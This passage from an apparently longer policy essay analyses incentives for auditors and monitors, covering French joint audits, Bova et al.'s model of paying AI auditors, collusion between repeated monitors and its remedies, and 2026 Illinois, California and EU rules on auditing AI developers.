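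An even split also works against the aim of helping smaller firms. Guo, Koch and Zhu estimated how companies would choose auditors under different rules. They found that a joint-audit rule would help firms outside the Big 4 less if it required a 50–50 split, because large companies would not trust a smaller firm with half the work and would hire two of the Big 4 instead.

It is unclear whether two big firms check better than a mixed pair of one big firm and one smaller one. Francis and colleagues found lower abnormal accruals in French companies with two Big 4 auditors, which fits the model of Deng and colleagues. Lobo and colleagues found that mixed pairs were better at making French companies write down acquisitions that had lost value and explain the losses. They describe two big firms as facing a prisoner's dilemma, because they share any damage to reputation and neither gains enough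 by pressing the client alone. The two studies use different measures, and companies choose their auditors, so neither study settles the question.

Liability could counter free riding if it depended on each firm's own work, as under Varian's negligence rule. The French requirements could supply the standard of care that such a rule needs. If the two firms instead split every loss equally, whatever each had done, a careless firm would pass half the cost of its mistakes to its partner.

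The UK government preferred to leave responsibility with one firm. In 2021 it proposed shared audits for large listed companies, in which a smaller firm would audit some subsidiaries but only the main auditor would sign the opinion on the whole group. This makes clear who must check the whole group, much as the safety lead did in the AI teams. The proposal was mainly meant to help smaller firms grow, and the government did not claim that it would make audits more accurate.

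Records of each firm's work would allow a better test than accruals. French auditors declare their activity to a national database, which H2A's *Rapport de suivi du marché 2025* (2025) uses to follow the market for auditing listed companies, banks and insurers. If researchers could link each firm's hours to the errors it found and to those the other firm found when reviewing its work, they could see whether a firm does less when the other does more, and whether the review makes up for the reduced work.

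## Markets and laws for auditing AI developers

French inspectors can open an audit firm's files and see whether it did its share of the work. A government that wants auditors for AI developers would find the auditors' work harder to judge, because the methods are new and few officials could tell a thorough audit of an AI system from a superficial one. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, asked which payments would lead auditors to invest in better methods under those conditions.

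### A market with good and poor auditors

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must work with an auditor. Each auditor first decides whether to be good or poor. A good auditor buys the tools and expertise to catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, but loses 1 on each company it audits because its fees don't cover the cost. A poor auditor catches no unsafe companies and breaks even.

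The companies compete in pairs to be first to market with a new AI capability. Each sees how good its auditor is and then follows one of three strategies: always develop safely, never develop safely, or develop safely only under a good auditor. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its winnings. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

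In one of the paper's examples, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% chance of disaster. Safety work costs 1, and the prize for winning is worth 100 per period of safe development. The table gives a company's resulting payoff.

| Company's choice | Under a poor auditor | Under a good auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, with a safe rival | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe, with a safe rival | 60 | 44 |
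| Safe, with an unsafe rival | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe, with an unsafe rival | 30 | 25 |

(The paper's own payoff table leaves the speed advantage out of the second row, but its other formulas imply it, so the figures here include it.)

Under a poor auditor, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would prefer the payoff of 49 when both are safe to the 30 when both are unsafe. Under a good auditor, each does better by being safe whatever its rival does, so good auditing changes behaviour here even though it misses 40% of unsafe companies.

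Bova et al. use the term "dilemma zone" for the conditions in which companies choose to be unsafe but would jointly gain from being safe. At a speed advantage of 1.5, this zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78%. Above that range, companies tend to choose safety anyway. Below it, safety rules count as overregulation in the model, because companies gain more from speed than they lose from disasters.

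### Three ways to pay an auditor

The government in the model cannot see an auditor's quality. It can pay every auditor a flat 1.2 per company. It can pay 1.2 only for each unsafe company an auditor catches, which Bova et al. call an adversarial incentive and an earlier version, *Both eyes open* (2023), calls a bounty. Or it can pay every auditor 1.2 but take the money back from any auditor that fails to catch an unsafe company, which Bova et al. call a vigilant incentive.

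Each cell below gives a good auditor's payoff and then a poor auditor's.

| Companies' strategy | Flat payment | Bounty | Vigilant payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe only under a good auditor | 0.2, 1.2 | −1, 0 | 0.2, 0 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2, 1.2 | −0.28, 0 | −0.57, 0 |
| Always safe | 0.2, 1.2 | −1, 0 | 0.2, 1.2 |

A good auditor earns more than a poor one in only one of the nine cells, where the government pays vigilantly and companies adjust to their auditor. A flat payment of any size raises both auditors' payoffs equally, so it cannot make the good auditor earn more. A bounty of any size also fails when companies adjust to their auditor, because they behave safely under a good auditor, who then has no violations to catch.

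With vigilant payments, the good auditor keeps its 1.2 because its companies are safe, while the poor auditor's companies are unsafe and it has to repay the money. The payment only needs to exceed 1, the extra cost of being good. (Against companies that are always unsafe, a good auditor keeps the payment just 36% of the time. The formula squares the 60% detection rate, apparently because the auditor has to catch both competitors.)

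Auditors choose first, so each can compare the results of being good and being poor, then pick the better option. Under vigilant payments, the better option is to be good. If auditors and companies chose at the same time, there would be two stable outcomes: good auditors with companies that adjust to them, and poor auditors with unsafe companies. The second is an under-checking equilibrium that exists under all three payment schemes, so vigilant payments add a better equilibrium without removing the bad one.

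### Why good auditing can fade

In Bova et al.'s model, auditors and companies mostly imitate their peers rather than work out the best reply. Each occasionally sees how a randomly chosen peer is doing, and the better the peer is doing, the more likely it is to be copied. Rarely, an auditor or company tries a new strategy. Bova et al. then calculate how much time the market spends in each state over the long run.

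With bounties, the market stays stuck with poor auditors and unsafe companies. With vigilant payments, many but not all auditors in the dilemma zone are good. Under a good auditor, companies that are always safe earn exactly as much as those that adjust to the auditor, so the always-safe strategy can spread by chance. When most companies are always safe, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so auditors stop investing. Unsafe companies then prosper and spread. Recovery is slow because a good auditor loses money on companies that are unsafe whoever audits them.

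The auditors in this cycle never audit the same company at the same time, but their efforts are still strategic substitutes once always-safe companies are common. A poor auditor free rides on the others, keeping its payment because their work has led companies to be safe.

A bounty alone gives monitors no reason to check once companies have become safe, much as verifiers stop checking when providers stop cheating. In Game 3, a reward for a lone discovery made checking the best choice, but a monitor there also loses 10 if it misses a fault that the other finds. That penalty keeps both checking when there is no reward left to collect. Vigilant payments supply this penalty, which a bounty lacks.

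Bova et al. also report that the market collapses if the government pays 20% of its incentive as bounties, but weakens only slightly if the share is 10%. They take this as further evidence against bounties, but the total incentive may simply be too small. If the total stays at 1.2, a 20% share leaves 0.96 for the vigilant part, which no longer covers the extra cost of 1, while a 10% share leaves 1.08, which does. A larger total might therefore support both.

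Ordinary bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for finding security flaws, avoid most of these problems. The company pays because it wants to know about the flaws, and it is usually not punished when somebody finds one. Bova et al. expect this to change if a regulator starts punishing companies for what bug hunters report.

Several of the model's assumptions favour vigilant payments. The benefit shrinks when the model has 10 AI companies instead of 50, because the companies' behaviour becomes more erratic. In reality, only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors. Bova et al. expect that including it would make good auditors rarer in a small market.

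The most important assumption is that the government always discovers when an auditor has let an unsafe company through. If it discovers only a fraction m of such cases, a poor auditor expects to lose 1.2 × m, so being a good auditor is profitable only if 1.2 × m > 1, or m > 83%. If the government discovers one in ten such cases, the payment has to exceed 10.

### Neglect returns when monitors meet again

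The auditors in this model have no colleague to collude with, but two monitors of the same developer have each other. If their contracts run for years, each can base its behaviour on what the other did before, so they can collude not to check and cancel the effect of the reward in Game 3. In that game, checking lowers a monitor's payoff by 4, a monitor loses 10 if only the other finds the fault, and finding it alone earns 5. In a single round, both monitors check and get −4 each, although both would get 0 if neither checked.

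Suppose the game repeats with no fixed end, and each monitor values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This weight is lower if the monitor is impatient or the pair may be split up. A monitor with a patience of 0.95 and a 95% chance of keeping the same partner has a δ of about 0.9.

The monitors can now sustain neglect by a simple rule: skip as long as both have always skipped, and check in every round after anybody has checked. A monitor that breaks the rule gains 5 − 4 = 1 immediately. It then gets −4 instead of 0 in every later round, which costs it

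4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ/(1 − δ).

Neglect is stable if the gain is no larger than the cost:

1 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ), so 1 − δ ≤ 4δ, and δ ≥ 0.2.

Even monitors who care very little about the future can therefore keep neglecting their work. The threat to start checking is believable because checking is each monitor's best choice in a single round. It is still an equilibrium for both to check in every round, so repetition brings back the multiple equilibria that the reward had removed.

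With a reward of R, breaking the rule gains R − 4. Neglect ends only if this exceeds 4δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

R > 4/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, the reward must exceed 4/0.1 = 40, eight times the original amount.

| Reward for a lone discovery | Neglect is stable if δ is at least |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 0.9 |

A reward as large as 41 creates another problem, because the monitors could take turns checking. In each round, one would check and earn 41 − 4 = 37 while the other skipped and lost 10. Each would gain 13.5 per round on average, compared with 0 from neglect. The client would still learn of every fault in this example, because checks are perfect. But it would pay 41 each time for a check that costs 4, and if checks were imperfect, it would lose the benefit of a second check.

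### Making collusion harder

In theory, a fixed end date removes neglect. Both monitors check in the last round because there are no later rounds to consider. Since they will check in that round whatever happens before it, they also check in the previous one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. But auditors who hope to have their contract renewed may not treat its end date as final.

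The client can also give monitors new partners. With a reward of 10, neglect requires a δ of at least 0.6. If the monitors' patience is 0.9, neglect fails once the chance of keeping the same partner is below 0.6/0.9, or about 67%. Changing partners works best when there are many monitors, since in a small market a former partner may soon return. It also has a drawback in tasks like Game 2, where a stable partner helps monitors trust each other and check.

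The client can also delay telling each monitor what the other has done, since a monitor can't punish its partner for checking until it finds out. Suppose the client pays 10 for lone discoveries but tells both monitors the results, and applies the rewards and penalties, only after every fifth round. A monitor that starts checking at the beginning of a batch then gains 6 in each of five rounds before its partner can react. At a patience of 0.9, these gains are worth 24.6 and the later losses 23.6, so mutual neglect is no longer stable. The client must be able to fix the faults without revealing the discoveries, which may be difficult.

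Leniency works against explicit agreements. Competition authorities use it against price-fixing cartels, cancelling or reducing the fine for the first member to report the others. Suppose two monitors have agreed not to check. The agreement is worth another 20 to each if both stay silent, and the fine is 40. The first to report pays nothing, and if both report, each has an even chance of being first.

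| | B stays silent | B reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stays silent | 20, 20 | −40, 0 |
| A reports | 0, −40 | −20, −20 |

Without leniency, A would pay 40 even if it reported first, so it would have no reason to report. With leniency, A should report if it thinks B will. Both staying silent is still an equilibrium, but each monitor will now stay silent only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. As in Game 2, the colluders may fail to coordinate because neither trusts the other enough.

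Paying the first reporter 25 as well makes reporting the better choice for each monitor, whatever the other does. Because 25 is less than the other monitor's fine, the pair would lose money by staging a report and sharing the proceeds.

None of this helps against tacit collusion, in which two monitors each notice that the other asks few questions but never discuss it. They have no explicit agreement to confess, and an authority would struggle to prove a tacit one. Rechecking their work is more promising because it can expose neglect regardless of the cause.

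### What Illinois requires

Three US state laws passed in 2026 deal with AI auditors, but their main audit provisions don't take effect until 2028 or 2029. No developer has yet been audited under them, so any claim about how they affect checking is an inference from their wording.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It covers Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no changes by the House.

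The audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results.

The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Bova et al. would call this a governance audit, which checks procedures. They contrast it with empirical audits, which measure a system's effects on people, and technical audits, which look for ways it can fail. Only empirical and technical audits provide direct evidence of danger, and they cost more than governance audits.

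In their model, a fee that doesn't depend on results resembles a flat payment. It removes the most obvious reason to approve a bad system, but gives a careful auditor no financial advantage over a careless one. A developer can also choose which auditors to rehire. Bova et al. expect that companies allowed to set the price will pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably, which would make the gap between good and poor auditors wider than 1.

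The act sets no penalty for an auditor that misses something, although the auditor might still be liable under contract law or other existing rules. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act.

If a developer changes auditors, the new auditor may see its predecessor's work, because the act gives auditors full versions of everything the developer has to publish, including earlier audit reports. The new auditor could then find what its predecessor missed, and the risk of embarrassment would give the predecessor a reason to check, as in Game 3. This would make the auditors' efforts complements. The new auditor could also copy the earlier conclusions to save work, as second inspectors searched less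 when they could see the first inspector's marks, which would make the efforts substitutes. Neither effect arises if the developer keeps the same auditor every year, which the act allows.

A developer's framework must also describe how it uses outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor can confirm, without retesting the model, that the developer hired them as promised. The two jobs are complementary, since a sound audit of procedures is worth more if the evaluations behind it are sound. But the auditor's fee doesn't depend on how carefully the evaluators worked, so the act gives it little financial reason to respond to their level of care.

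MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the law's 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise it requires. If few firms are ready by then, one firm may audit several developers, and a blind spot in its method would affect all of them.

### California's two laws

California has focused on who may call itself an AI auditor, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations. A developer that does may pay the market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result.

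Under the law, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Under an early draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Any valid certificate would have brought the same protection, so developers would have had a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. Under the final wording, an injured person can point out a weak audit in court, so a developer has some reason to pay for a good one.

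SB 813 also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable by accepting audits prepared for similar requirements. Illinois has a comparable provision, which lets a developer follow a federal regime instead if that regime includes equivalent audits. This saves money but probably makes monitors' efforts substitutes. Once one audit satisfies several authorities, nobody needs to pay for a second, and a fault that the first auditor missed goes undetected by all of them.

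The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work, seeking a job with a client during an audit, or assigning anyone who held a relevant post at the client in the previous 12 months. Each report must list what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access to information.

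Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The state agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. For licensed accountants, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least 10 years, so an investigator could see what an auditor examined even if a fault were discovered years later.

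Of the three laws, this one is closest to a vigilant incentive, because an auditor that does poor work could lose future income. The resemblance is limited because the law punishes breaches of its rules, and a careful auditor can miss a fault without breaching them. A rival that finds the fault can file a complaint, which would make auditors' efforts complements, as in Game 3. But the law doesn't require auditors to share their files with one another, so rivals may rarely find grounds for a complaint.

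### Public evaluators and voluntary commitments

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer doesn't control who checks. The Commission can do this if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. A developer that violates the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

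These terms suggest that public and private efforts will be substitutes. The Commission has less reason to run an evaluation if the developer and its own evaluators supply convincing documents, and more reason if the documents are thin or doubtful. This arrangement is useful as long as the Commission can recognise poor work. If it can't, a well-presented but careless report could lead both sides to check too little.

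| Rule | Who chooses the monitor | Access to other monitors' work | Who answers for a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A new auditor can read earlier reports in full | The developer, for its own violations |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Not required | The auditor can lose its designation for poor practice |
| California AB 1405 | The developer | Not required | The auditor can lose its registration for breaking the rules |
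| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission can demand the developer's documents | The developer, for its own violations |

Some arrangements, such as the White House accord of 2026, are voluntary and have no law behind them. A company that signs the accord and falls short risks its reputation but faces no fine under the accord. Strict auditing can also slow a company down while its rivals move ahead. Developers are therefore likely to treat their commitments as complements, meaning that each is more willing to accept strict auditing if it expects the others to do so.

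Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic has begun doing so with METR. An outside reader can make internal checks more thorough, as happened when Anthropic's staff prepared transcripts of the Irregular evaluations for METR. That is one case, and the effect could reverse if employees came to rely on the embedded evaluators to find problems. A developer could guard against this by recording its own staff's findings before showing the evaluators the material.

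### Dividing the work between public and private auditors

A government could avoid the problem of poor private auditors by inspecting the companies itself. Bova et al. find that a public regulator with the same 60% detection rate would deter all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, because it never becomes a poor auditor. But it would also keep slowing companies down outside the zone, where private auditors on vigilant payments mostly stop investing because their work doesn't deter anybody and they lose the payment.

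This advantage depends on how one counts harm. In the basic model, a disaster harms only the company that causes it, and social welfare is the sum of the companies' payoffs. In an example with a speed advantage of 4 and a 50% risk of disaster, Bova et al. conclude that auditing would mainly cause overregulation. When they add harm to the public worth 20% of the benefit of getting new AI early, auditing looks much better and they consider overregulation a minor concern. This removes most of their case against a strict public regulator.

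Private auditors may also attract specialists whom a government can't hire, and a developer may find it harder to win over many auditors than a single agency. The second advantage is weaker where the developer picks its auditor, because it needs to win over only one.

Bova et al. see private auditors and the government as complements. The auditors do the detailed work, while the government sets the targets and monitors the market well enough to discover what the auditors miss. The better the government monitors the market, the less it has to pay.

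The government can pay much less if it also fines negligent auditors. If it discovers a tenth of all misses, it could pay 1.1 instead of more than 10, and fine a negligent auditor 9 in addition to taking back the payment. A negligent auditor would then expect to lose 0.1 × (1.1 + 9) = 1.01, slightly more than the 1 it saves by being negligent. Bova et al. find that a large enough penalty eliminates low-quality auditing except where risks are lowest. They warn that if good auditors also faced a serious risk of being fined, nobody might want the job. Fining auditors only for careless work, not for every miss, would reduce that risk, but the government would then have to inspect their files.

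Public rechecks would also make it harder for two private monitors to sustain an agreement to neglect their work. In the repeated game with a reward of 5 and a δ of 0.9, suppose a public inspector rechecks a share s of the systems that both monitors have passed. Each monitor loses 10 when the inspector finds the fault, so neglect lowers its expected payoff by 10s per round. Breaking the agreement brings 1 now and −4 in every later round, which is equivalent to −3.5 per round. The agreement therefore breaks down when s is above 35%. That is a lot of rechecking, but raising the penalty to 100 would reduce the required share to 3.5%.

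The inspector must penalise private auditors for the faults it finds in systems they passed. If it quietly arranged repairs instead, auditors could leave the checking to it, as in Glover's example of headquarters rescuing failing projects. It should also choose systems unpredictably, so that auditors can't limit their careful checks to the ones it will retest. Planted faults must be hard to recognise for the same reason. Neither Illinois nor California requires its agency to retest any systems that private auditors have passed.
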